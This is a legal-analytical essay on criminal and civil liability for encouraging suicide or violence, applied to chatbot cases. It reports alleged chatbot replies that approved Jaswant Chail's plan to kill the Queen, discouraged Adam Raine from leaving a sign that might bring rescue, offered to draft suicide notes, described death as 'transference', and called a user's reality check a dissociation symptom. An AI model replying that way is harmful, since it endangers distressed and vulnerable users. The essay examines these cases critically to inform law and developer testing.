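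Only the first safeguard, the requirement of intent, gives the charities much protection. A counsellor might tell a client, "It makes sense that this brings you relief," to keep him talking. Another reader, or the same client on a worse day, could take the sentence as approval. It is arguably capable of encouraging self-harm, but the counsellor is safe because she doesn't intend that. Section 136 further weakens the second safeguard, the requirement of capability, by letting a prosecutor rely on facts that existed only in the defendant's mind.

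The requirement to prove intention gives less protection to people who are in despair themselves. Two strangers who meet on a forum and urge each other to go through with suicide may each intend what the Suicide Act forbids. Their main protection is that a charge needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who can refuse it. Sections 135 and 136, on self-harm, contain no similar requirement.

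Levitt's answer about therapeutic cases is only partly reassuring, because prosecutors had been using section 184 for less than two years when she gave it, and a charity that had stopped giving frank advice out of fear would not appear in their files.

A developer that applies the English test to its chatbot can check whether a reply is capable of encouraging self-harm, but the chatbot has no intention in the sense that a court would require. Without the intention requirement, the developer would have to condemn the counsellor's sentence along with Webb's messages. The developer would need a substitute for intention, perhaps the purpose that a reasonable reader would see in the reply, given everything the user had already written.

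### Minnesota's narrower line

The Minnesota Supreme Court gave the speaker's intention less weight. Although William Melchert-Dinkel had intended his victims to die, the court left only the ban on assisting suicide in place. His guilt therefore depended on what practical help he had given, however hard he had urged them to kill themselves. In 2014 the trial judge reconsidered the case on that basis and convicted him of assisting Mark Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Nadia Kajouji's. The next year the state's Court of Appeals upheld the first conviction and overturned the second.

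Minnesota law would have been more favorable to Webb. The Crown Prosecution Service says that he gave the woman suicide methods and told her that she had nothing to live for. A Minnesota prosecutor could try to build a case of assistance on the methods, but the rest of what he told her, which may have done more to wear her down, could not support a charge of encouraging suicide.

The English approach has the advantage of letting police act early. Webb's victim was alive when they arrested him, and he would have been guilty even if she had never hurt herself. Where encouragement is not an offence, prosecutors may have to wait for a death and then charge manslaughter, as Massachusetts prosecutors did with Michelle Carter over her boyfriend's suicide.

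Minnesota's approach gives people more room to talk honestly. A member of a support group can tell another that wanting to die is understandable, and a campaigner can argue that a terminally ill patient would be right to choose death, without worrying about how a prosecutor might interpret their motives. In England the same people would probably be safe too, but they would depend on a jury or an official believing them.

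The Minnesota rule gave less protection to Final Exit Network, the right-to-die organisation. Its conviction over the 2007 death of Doreen Dunn, a woman who had lived with chronic pain, survived the appeal. The judges did not need to find that anyone in the organisation wished her ill. Minnesota therefore punishes a sympathetic organisation for giving instructions while protecting encouragement from a cruel man. English law could cover both, and leaves prosecutors to decide whom to charge.

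In criminal law, the choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much one trusts prosecutors, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Minnesota's line seems the worse guide for testing chatbots. A developer who tested only for assistance would pass a chatbot that refused every request for instructions but spent weeks telling a lonely user that nobody would miss him.

### The Replika messages in *R v Chail*

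On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the sovereign, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital.

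Chail had spent much of that December talking to a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika and named Sarai. BBC News' *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports more than 5,000 messages, or over 200 a day from when he joined the app on December 2. The judge described a handful of them in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

On December 5 Chail told the chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On December 11 the chatbot asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose. He replied that he would probably die, and it answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it replied that it did not think so.

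On December 17 he wrote, "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family." According to press reports, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned. In Hilliard's words, "She reassured him that this would be alright." On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

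No one prosecuted Replika or its makers. If a human friend had typed the chatbot's side of the conversation, the obvious charge in English law would be encouraging murder under section 44. The message "That's very wise", sent to a man who had just named his target, could plainly encourage him.

The reply of December 22 is a better test, because it is harmless on its own. Someone might give the same reassurance to a friend who wanted to move a dental appointment. Only someone who had read the message of December 17 would know what Chail was asking permission to do. The reply of December 13 also has to be judged in context. Telling an anxious person that he isn't mad is usually kind, but here it may have removed a doubt that could have stopped him.

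English law lets a jury read such messages together. The Suicide Act, the Serious Crime Act and section 184 provide that an "act" includes a course of conduct, and the new section 135 refers to "any conduct". A prosecutor could therefore present three weeks of replies as one act of encouragement, whereas an American prosecutor relying on incitement would need a message sent shortly before the attack.

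The whole conversation also contains evidence for the defence. Chail told police that while hiding in the castle grounds he remembered what "the woman" had told him earlier that month, "that my purpose was to live". He said this was why he came out and approached the officer, and Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan because he remembered it. Although the chatbot had approved of the killing, one of its earlier replies seems to have helped prevent it.

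That reply would not clear the imagined friend. Encouragement is complete when the words reach the listener, so a sensible message on December 11 could not cancel an approving one on December 17. But the sensible message might help the friend deny wanting the Queen dead. He could also argue that he had thought it was a game. Chail called himself a Sith, after the villains in *Star Wars*, and on December 9 the chatbot had asked him how he felt about role play. Webb lost that excuse because he had watched his victim hurt herself, whereas Chail's companion had only text. Some of that text was oddly practical for a fantasy. Chail mentioned testing something to hide his scent, wondered whether his target would be in the expected place, and asked about bringing the date forward.

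It is much less clear that the chatbot changed what Chail did. He had formed the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail's idea of killing the Queen came before his psychosis. But two psychiatrists who disagreed about much else thought the chatbot might have played some part. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, believed that his loneliness and depression would have made him "particularly vulnerable to the encouragement" it appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, doubted that Chail was psychotic at all but thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Chail told Brown that the figures he thought of as angels, including Sarai, had never told him to assassinate the Queen, "just encouraged him."

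A jury considering a charge of encouragement would not have to settle any of this. It could find the December 17 reply capable of encouraging murder even if it was sure that Chail would have gone to Windsor anyway. A model could therefore fail the same test without having influenced anyone. This makes the test practical for developers, who can read a model's replies but usually can't find out what a user would have done without them.

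A developer using the test would still have to decide how much of a conversation to judge at once. If it averaged over the whole exchange, the chatbot would look almost perfectly safe, because half a dozen approving replies among Chail's 5,000 messages are only about a tenth of one per cent. Scoring every reply in isolation would miss the one on December 22. The developer would do better to judge each reply in light of everything the user had written up to that point, and to treat a single approving answer to a murder plan as a failure, even if the model had given a wiser answer the week before.

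## Causation when the listener makes the final choice

A prosecutor who charges manslaughter, and not just encouragement, must prove that the words made a difference, and a family that sues over a death must prove the same. This is difficult because the person who died took the last step.

Factual causation depends on what would have happened without the act in question. Suppose a man's brother tells him every evening for a month that the family would be better off without him, and the man kills himself. The brother's words were a factual cause only if the man would not have died that night without them. By the same test, the loss of his job and a friend's decision to cancel dinner may also have been causes. Legal causation narrows this list. Nobody would hold the friend responsible for the death, and the usual reason for excusing the brother too is that the man made his own decision.

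### A free, deliberate and informed act

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard account of the principle that courts normally stop holding a person responsible for a result when a second person steps in and acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams made the same point in 1989. He wrote that urging people to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause the act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. He meant that the law treats an adult's choice as the start of a new chain of causation, whatever came before it.

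The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, recounts that a man asked Kennedy for something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care that he did not go to sleep permanently, then prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the conviction. It held that a supplier in such a case is never guilty of manslaughter if the person who died was "a fully-informed and responsible adult".

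But the judges accepted that the law makes exceptions for the young, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for choices made under duress, deception or mistake. Many people who turn to a chatbot in despair might fall within one of these exceptions.

How much a listener must know is still in dispute. A jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, 69, who died in 2015 after drinking whisky that Field had provided. Prosecutors argued that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed, because he did not know that Field wanted him dead. One panel of the Court of Appeal accepted this argument in 2021, but another rejected it in April 2026 (Court of Appeal, 2026). The second panel reasoned that Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar had chosen to do, and that Field's position was much like Kennedy's. It also found serious faults in the jury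 directions. It quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, but let the prosecution appeal to the Supreme Court because the two panels had contradicted each other.

If the 2026 ruling stands, a choice can count as informed even when the listener is badly wrong about who is talking to him. A user who believes a chatbot loves him has made that sort of mistake. A mistake about the act itself ought to matter more. Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges that Gemini told him he was choosing "to arrive". If he believed death would take him somewhere, a lawyer could argue that he did not understand what he was choosing.

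Even a carefully considered decision to die does not always break the chain of causation. In *R v Wallace* (2018), Berlinah Wallace attacked her former partner, Mark van Dongen, and left him paralysed and in great pain. More than a year later, doctors in Belgium ended his life at his request, as Belgian law allows. The trial judge thought that his decision and the doctors' had broken the chain, and took the murder charge away from the jury. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that jurors could treat the request as a direct response to the injuries, and so not as the kind of free choice that relieves an attacker of responsibility. A second jury acquitted Wallace of murder but convicted her of the attack.

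The comparison between van Dongen's position and that of someone driven to despair by a chatbot is weaker than it looks, though a bereaved family could make it. Wallace's attack was a serious crime in itself, doctors could describe exactly what it had done to van Dongen, and nobody doubted that the injuries were the reason he wanted to die. Despair after months of conversation with a chatbot may have many other causes.

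### The final phone call in *Commonwealth v. Carter*

Massachusetts judges have gone a long way towards treating words alone as a cause of death. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide at 18 in July 2014. They had met two years earlier but rarely saw each other, so most of their relationship took place by text and phone.

Justice Kafker (2019), writing for the state's Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter*, set out the evidence. Roy had attempted suicide several times since October 2012, each time abandoning the attempt or seeking rescue. In early June 2014, Carter asked him to join her at a psychiatric hospital, where she was going for treatment of an eating disorder. He refused, and her messages then changed. She helped him plan his death, assured him that his family would cope, and scolded him for putting it off. She made him promise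 to go through with it and told him that "u can't break a promise."

Two days before he died, she texted friends that he was missing, although she was in touch with him. Prosecutors called this a "dry run" and argued that she wanted her friends' attention and feared they would see her as a liar if he lived.

On the evening of July 12, Roy parked his truck and began his suicide attempt. Phone records show two calls between him and Carter, each lasting more than 40 minutes, but nobody recorded them. The crucial evidence was a text Carter sent to a friend on September 15. She wrote that Roy had got out of the truck because "he got scared" and that she "fucking told him to get back in."

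A judge tried Carter in 2017 without a jury. He found that her conduct from June 30 to July 12 was wanton or reckless, which is the fault element for involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts, but that it had not caused Roy's death. Until Roy left the truck, he was causing his own death, having done the research, obtained what he needed and chosen the place. The judge said that Roy "breaks that chain of self-causation" by getting out, just as he had abandoned his earlier attempts. Carter, who knew his fears and doubts, then told him to get back in, and he obeyed. The judge found that this instruction caused his death. He sentenced her to two and a half years, of which she was to serve 15 months.

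The judge decided that the call, not the messages, had caused the death. The court had no recording of the call, but it had a nearly complete record of the messages.

In 2016, the Supreme Judicial Court had allowed the case to go to trial, ruling that words could in some circumstances "overcome a person's willpower to live" and so cause a suicide. In their second appeal, Carter's lawyers argued that the trial judge had never expressly found that she coerced Roy. Kafker replied that the judge's finding of causation "includes the concept of coercion, in the sense of overpowering the victim's will." The court therefore upheld a conviction that depended on Carter having overpowered Roy's will, although the trial judge had not used those words.

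#### What she failed to do

The trial judge also blamed Carter for doing nothing after she sent Roy back to the truck. Under Massachusetts law, someone who creates a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it. In the precedent, people accidentally started a warehouse fire and left without reporting it, and firefighters died. The judge reasoned that Carter had created a similar duty by sending Roy back. She could have called the police or his family, or simply told him to get out.

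Carter's lawyers, Marx, Fick and colleagues (2018), objected in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant Michelle Carter* that every earlier case involved a physical act, such as starting a fire or supplying heroin. They also argued that nobody had proved help would have saved Roy. The medical examiner could not say when he had died, and there was no evidence that Carter knew where he had parked or that he would have got out if she had told him to. In 2012 the same court had overturned the manslaughter conviction of a woman who failed to summon help while giving birth, because one could only speculate that help would have saved her baby.

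Kafker's main answer was that the conviction did not rest solely on Carter's failure to act, because the judge also found that she ordered Roy back into the truck. He seems to have had to rely on that finding. But the defence doubted that Roy would have obeyed an order to get out, and the same doubt applies to the order to get back in. If her text is accurate, he did get back in, but he might have done so because his fear had passed.

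#### Speech and proof

Carter claimed that the First Amendment protected her words. Kafker treated them as speech integral to a crime. That exception failed in the Melchert-Dinkel case because suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, but in Massachusetts the crime was manslaughter. He wrote that the court was not punishing "words alone" but "reckless or wanton words causing death." He added that the conviction would pass even strict scrutiny, because it did not threaten general debate about suicide or a family's conversation with a terminally ill adult.

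On this reasoning, causation decides who is to blame for a death and helps decide whether the speaker had a constitutional right to say the words. If the judge was wrong about the phone call, he convicted Carter for speech that may have been protected.

Marx and Carter's other lawyers therefore attacked the September text. They pointed out that Carter had sent hundreds of messages about Roy's death and claimed in only this one that she had ordered him back into the truck. She sent it two months after he died, in a rambling confession of guilt to another teenager. She was not there and could not have seen whether he left the truck. The prosecutor needed the judge to believe this message but had accused her of lying in others.

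Massachusetts does not let a court convict on a confession alone, but Kafker explained that the rule requires only some evidence that the crime was real and not imaginary. Roy's death, the phone records and the earlier messages easily met that requirement, but none of them confirms the sentence in the text message on which the verdict depended. Lonely teenagers sometimes exaggerate their part in a tragedy, and a grieving person may feel responsible for something she did not cause. The text could still be true, and it fits what Roy had done in earlier attempts, but it seems weak support for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

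The defence also relied on Roy's suicide note, which thanked Carter for her "effort and kindness". The note is limited evidence in her favour, because people often feel grateful to someone who is manipulating them.

### Months of abuse and no final command

Prosecutors in Boston soon tried to extend the ruling. Alexander Urtula, a student at Boston College, died by suicide on May 20, 2019, the day of his graduation. A grand jury charged his girlfriend, Inyoung You, with involuntary manslaughter. *Application of Defendant Inyoung You for Direct Appellate Review*, by her lawyers Stern, Cooper and colleagues (2021), reproduces the trial court's summary of the evidence. According to that summary, the couple had exchanged about 75,000 texts in the last two months or so. Inyoung You called him worthless, demanded that he cut himself off from friends, and repeatedly told him to kill himself. He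 began to refer to himself as her "slave".

On the last morning she behaved quite differently from Carter. When Urtula wrote to say goodbye, You begged him to stop. She sent 115 more messages in the next 49 minutes, none of which he read. She also told his brother where Urtula was and rushed to find him. She did not call the emergency services, though the brother told her to.

The prosecution's first theory was that You had failed to do enough that morning. The judge dismissed it in January 2021, finding no reason to believe that You had deliberately failed to act. She allowed the second theory, that 18 months of abuse had overwhelmed Urtula's will to live, to go forward. In her view, the *Carter* decisions did not require the words to come immediately before the death. A physician had told the grand jury that Urtula would not have died "but for" the abuse, and that by the end it had destroyed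 his will to live.

Stern and his colleagues replied that the trial judge in Carter's case had rejected that idea. The judge had found that weeks of pressure from Carter did not cause Roy's death, even though she had been helping him plan it. In You's case the prosecution had only accumulated pressure. The lawyers asked whether, if such pressure were enough, every suicide after a deeply unhappy relationship would be a possible manslaughter case.

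Inyoung You pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter in December 2021 and received a suspended sentence with ten years' probation. No appeal court ruled on the prosecution's theory. Her plea settled her own guilt, but it is weak evidence of whether a jury or the state's highest court would have accepted that theory.

This theory still fits most conversations with chatbots best, because few contain an order like the one to go back to the truck, and many go on for months. It is also psychologically plausible that 18 months of cruelty harmed Urtula more than any single message could have, so a rule that covers only the last few minutes may miss the most dangerous speakers. However, it is hard to prove that such speakers were dangerous to the particular listener.

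### Can words overpower a will?

To say that a speaker overpowered someone's will is to make several claims at once:

- Shortly before the words, the person wanted to live, or at least was undecided.
- The words changed that.
- They worked by pressure that he could not resist, and not by giving him reasons that he accepted.
- Without them, he would not have died when he did.

In Carter's case, some of the evidence for the first claim does not depend on the death. Roy had abandoned every previous attempt, and if the text is true he had just abandoned this one. The evidence about pressure is much weaker. Carter had urged him to act on several nights between July 4 and July 12, and he had put it off. He had also refused to go to hospital with her. Her words had failed many times to overpower his will. Perhaps he was more exhausted or frightened on the last night, but then his condition was part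 of the cause, and the judge had little to measure that condition by except the fact that he died.

You's lawyers made this objection more generally. Investigators who start with a suicide and work backwards will always find someone who, by the end, no longer wanted to live. The death cannot show whether someone else destroyed the person's wish to live, whether illness did, or whether the person reached the decision alone. The only person who might know is dead, and Stern and his colleagues argued that science has no reliable method for recovering that person's reasons. The physician's opinion about Urtula may have been right, but it is hard to see what evidence could have proved it wrong.

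To learn whether certain words are irresistible, a researcher would need to know how many people in a similar state heard them and survived. Those people seldom appear in a trial, because prosecutors can charge someone with causing a death only if a death occurred.

A jury faced this problem in 1816, in a Massachusetts case that Kafker cited. A prisoner had urged the man in the next cell to kill himself hours before he was due to be publicly hanged, so the man had reasons of his own to do it. The jury instructions said that advice alone could make someone guilty of homicide. But as Carter's lawyers noted, the jurors acquitted because the evidence left a doubt whether the advice was "in any measure, the procuring cause".

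The idea of an overpowered will works best where there is an observable reversal, in which someone backs away, a speaker sends him back, and he goes. It works poorly for slow persuasion, because there may be no moment when the listener would clearly have chosen otherwise. A developer can test for the reversal without resolving questions about free will, by giving a model a simulated user who has just started to reconsider and checking whether the reply helps him back away or presses him to continue.

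### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them. According to their complaint, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to feel they had done something wrong, and ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival, then offered to help him write a note. The parents also allege that when he thought of leaving a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot urged him not to.

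If that last exchange happened as the family says, it resembles Roy's leaving the truck, because a boy considered a way to be rescued and the reply discouraged it. But Roy supposedly went back within minutes, while a lawyer for the Raines would have to connect the reply to a later death through whatever Adam did, read and thought in between.

The suit is civil and, like Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, concerns a product as well as its words. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The parents also complain that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. A court could therefore ask, more precisely, whether Adam would have lived if the system had ended those conversations.

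In its answer, filed in November 2025 and reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

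Adam's history bears on factual causation because someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts might have died without any encouragement. But it is not decisive, since such a person may also be the easiest to influence, and a wrongdoer is generally liable even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. The number of referrals does not prove much by itself either. Adam evidently received over 100 suggestions to get help and died anyway. OpenAI can argue that this shows the chatbot had little power over him, while his parents can argue that its other replies undid the effect of those suggestions.

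Adam's age helps his parents with legal causation. The rule in *Kennedy* covers fully informed, responsible adults. *Kennedy* is English law and would not bind a California court, but American judges also often treat suicide as the person's own deliberate act. That argument is less convincing for Adam, who was 16.

Adam's parents have the chat logs, so unlike the prosecutors in Carter's case, they don't need to reconstruct the conversation from a confession sent two months later. But the logs show only what the chatbot wrote and how Adam replied. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* quotes Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Habib said that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot led his son to think that someone of his character was bound to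 suffer. The count is easy to check, but it doesn't establish how the words affected Mathias.

The families might instead rely on the duty to act after creating a risk. Carter was on the phone during the attempt, but a company ordinarily has no employee reading the conversation as it happens, so the families would first have to show what its systems had detected. OpenAI is already making a related argument in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

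In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the Raines' case. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, says in its *Case Update* that the cases concern the model GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact. By December 1 the number of suits had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

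Coordination saves the lawyers from arguing the same points 33 times, but the court must still decide causation separately for each person. Even if the court found that GPT-4o was dangerous in general, it would have to decide whether each person would otherwise have lived.

### A hypothetical: 50 extra deaths that nobody can prove

In an example with invented figures, a million distressed people use a chatbot for a year. Without it, 100 of them would have died by suicide. The chatbot multiplies each person's risk by a factor R.

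If R is 1.5, 150 people die, so the chatbot is responsible for 50 extra deaths, a third of the total. In general there are 100 × R deaths, of which 100 × (R − 1) are extra. Dividing the extra deaths by the total gives the share due to exposure, (R − 1)/R. The starting figure of 100 cancels out, so the share doesn't depend on the size of the group.

| R | Total deaths | Extra deaths | Share due to the chatbot |
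|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

Suppose that all 150 families sue, R is 1.5, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes one death from another. Each family can show a 33 per cent chance that the death would not have happened without the chatbot. A civil court requires more than 50 per cent, so every family loses, although 50 of the 150 people would have lived without the chatbot. To win on these statistics, the families would need R to be greater than 2, because at exactly 2 the chance is only 50 per cent.

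If R were 3, the errors would run in the other direction. Of the 300 people who would die, 100 would have died anyway, but each family could show a 67 per cent chance of causation, so all 300 families could win.

A criminal court would require even stronger proof. Judges generally do not translate "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage, but if 95 per cent were enough, R would have to be at least 20. Even then, many people would be uneasy about convicting anyone, because one death in 20 would still have happened without the chatbot and no one could tell from the statistics which one.

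The calculation makes assumptions that real data may not satisfy. The most important is that R measures the chatbot's effect, not differences between the people who use it and those who don't. If people turn to chatbots because they are already in crisis, users will die more often than other people even if the chatbot is harmless. A fair estimate of R would have to compare users with equally distressed people who did not use the chatbot.

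The calculation also assumes that the chatbot never prevents a suicide. Suppose that it talks 20 of the original 100 people out of suicide but pushes 70 others into it. The total is still 150 and the increase is still 50, but the chatbot has caused 70 deaths, or 47 per cent of the total. Jaswant Singh Chail's companion approved of his plan but also told him that his purpose was to live, which suggests that a chatbot can both encourage and discourage harm.

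A yearly count of deaths also doesn't show whether the chatbot hastened one. If the chatbot brings a death forward from November to March of the same year, the count stays the same, but the law treats hastening a death as causing it.

The odds are an equal one in three only because the example leaves out everything else about each person. Real families would have chat logs. A log showing that a user had decided to get help, and that the chatbot talked him out of it an hour before he died, would raise the odds in his case. A log showing only a few questions about homework would lower them. Some of the 50 deaths might then become provable, but many probably would not, particularly where the chatbot's influence was one of several and built up slowly.

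A developer does not have to identify the 50 to compare two versions of its model and decide which to release. If a change to the model would lower R from 1.5 to 1.1, the developer should expect 110 deaths instead of 150, though it will never know which 40 people it saved. A court does need to know about the individual, because it has to decide whether to take money or liberty from a defendant over what happened to that person.

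A developer would have trouble measuring R directly. It should not expose distressed people to a model it suspects of encouraging suicide in order to count the deaths, and the counts would be too small to show much anyway. If it expected 10 deaths and saw 15, the difference could easily be chance. It would have to measure something that happens earlier, such as how often the model discourages a wavering user from telling his family. Nobody knows exactly how many deaths a given change in that rate would prevent, but the developer can reduce the rate in tests with simulated users before real users are exposed to the model.

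## The vulnerable listener

When a family sues an AI company over a suicide, the company will often reply that the person was already unwell, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. This can help the company by suggesting that the person would have died anyway. But the person's vulnerability can also help the family. It can make a wrongdoer liable for a worse result than anyone expected, show that a speaker who knew about it was at fault, or undermine the claim that the listener chose freely. Each of the family's arguments needs different evidence, and the family may be able to prove one without the others.

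### The victim as the wrongdoer finds her

Robert Blaue stabbed Jacolyn Woodhead, a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion because of her faith and died. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he appealed on the ground that her refusal had broken the link between the stabbing and her death. In *R v Blaue* (1975), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Someone who attacks a person with an unusually thin skull is responsible for the death, even if the same blow would only have bruised anyone else. The court applied the same rule to a victim's religious beliefs.

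The rule only extends responsibility for an act that was already wrong, as stabbing is whoever the victim is. This limits a bereaved family who might say that a user's depression, or his faith in what a chatbot told him, was likewise part of the person the company found. Suppose a chatbot tells a grieving man that his late mother would want him to be at peace. Most people would find this comforting, but he takes it as permission to join her in death. His fragility does not make the reply wrongful, and his family would first have to show that it was careless or criminal. If they did, the company could not escape responsibility by arguing that a less vulnerable user would have been unharmed.

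The comparison with a stabbing is also imperfect, because Woodhead died of a wound that Blaue had given her, and her refusal only left it untreated. Someone who acts on words has no such wound, so a court may still treat his decision as the real cause.

### What the speaker knew

Blaue's liability for Woodhead's death did not depend on his knowing anything about her religion. Knowledge matters much more in deciding whether a speaker was at fault, because nobody can consciously take a risk they are unaware of. "Stop putting it off" is ordinary advice to a colleague with an unfinished tax return, but it is encouragement when said to a man who has just explained that he means to die tonight. That speaker can hardly claim not to have seen the danger. Michelle Carter knew about Conrad Roy's earlier suicide attempts, and William Melchert-Dinkel looked for his listeners on suicide websites.

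If a person hides his despair, his family will therefore have a harder time proving fault, even though the *Blaue* rule would help them on the extent of the harm. Chatbot users, by contrast, often disclose a great deal, and the dispute is over whether the company counts as knowing what they typed.

### The Sirius case

Deception can weaken a listener's choice so much that the law treats the speaker as the one who acted. The best-known example is a 1983 case from Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the early 1970s a man met an insecure young woman at a discotheque, and over several years of long telephone calls he became her adviser on everything. He told her he came from the star Sirius and that his task was to help a few valuable people live on after their bodies had gone. Eventually he said a new body was waiting for her in a red room near Lake Geneva, which she could have once she left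 her old one. She took out life insurance naming him as beneficiary and followed his instructions, but survived.

German law did not ordinarily punish people for helping with a freely chosen suicide, so prosecutors had to show that the man had tried to kill the woman himself by using her as his instrument. The judges said this depended on the kind of mistake she had made. She did not think she was ending her life, and she disapproved of suicide. He had hidden from her that she was about to die, and because he understood what was happening and she did not, he was in control. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder.

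Peter Farquhar was wrong only about why Benjamin Field had given him whisky. The woman in Germany was wrong about death.

Jonathan Gavalas, on his family's account, falls somewhere between them. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports the family's allegation that Gemini drafted a suicide note for him, describing his death as an upload of his consciousness to a pocket universe where his "AI wife" would be. According to Chow (2026), in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, the chatbot allegedly called this "transference". But Gavalas also said several times that he was afraid of dying, which suggests that he partly understood that he would die. Many religious people expect another life and still understand what dying is. The woman in the Sirius case, by contrast, expected to wake up in a body in Switzerland and carry on living. A pocket universe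 is harder to classify, and a person in a delusional state may well believe two incompatible things at once.

The German doctrine also requires someone who knows the truth and exploits the victim's ignorance. The man who claimed to be from Sirius stood to collect the insurance. Nobody has suggested that anyone at Google wanted Gavalas to die. Developers could still use the court's distinction to check whether a model ever describes death to a suicidal user as a journey, a transfer or a reunion. Such replies can hide the fact that the act would end the user's life, whether or not anyone intended them to.

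### Vulnerability that grows during the conversation

The woman in the Sirius case was insecure when the man met her, but she came to believe in the red room only after he had spent years persuading her. Dependence, isolation and delusion can develop while two parties are talking, and the speaker may be helping to produce them. Lawyers and regulators tend to think of vulnerability as something a person already has, such as youth, old age or illness.

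The complaint in the Gavalas case, which Gavalas's father, Joel, filed in a federal court in California on March 4, 2026, describes this second process. Gavalas worked in the family's debt relief business. He was going through a difficult divorce and had pleaded not guilty to a domestic violence charge. In August 2025 he began using Gemini for shopping, writing and travel plans. Within about six weeks, the family alleges, he was caught up in an imaginary conspiracy. They say that Gemini described his father as a foreign asset and told him to cut off contact. They also say that when he sent a photograph of a car's number plate, Gemini replied that federal agents had followed him home. In late September he drove to the area around Miami airport with knives, hoping to intercept a truck that never came, and he died a few days later.

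Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. But Chow reports that the complaint includes an August exchange in which Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly told him no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". If this is accurate, he was trying to check what was real, and the reply treated his attempt as a symptom. Jaswant Singh Chail similarly asked his Replika companion whether he was delusional.

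Long conversations may be riskier in general. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Chow that guardrails seem to become more fragile as conversations go on. She noted that Google had made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in the month that Gavalas started using it. OpenAI has said it needs to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. A developer that tests only the first few replies will miss vulnerability that takes six weeks to appear, and may miss its own model's part in creating it.

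### The European ban and the people outside it

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

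The words "or the effect" allow a regulator to act without proving that anyone at the company meant to exploit anybody. The ban is wider than the English encouragement offences in that respect, but it is also much narrower because the vulnerability must come from one of the listed sources.

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the draft version, which covered only specific groups defined by age or disability. She argued that it treated only some groups as open to manipulation. In her view, machine learning is dangerous because it can find a particular individual's weak points and adjust to them without the person noticing. A human manipulator may know a few of a target's habits, but a machine can build a detailed profile and keep updating it from the target's reactions without fatigue.

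The final text addresses part of this criticism. It protects individuals as well as groups and adds social and economic circumstances as sources of vulnerability, so it could cover a system that exploits someone's extreme poverty. But it still leaves out a great deal, including loneliness. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it might fall under the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques.

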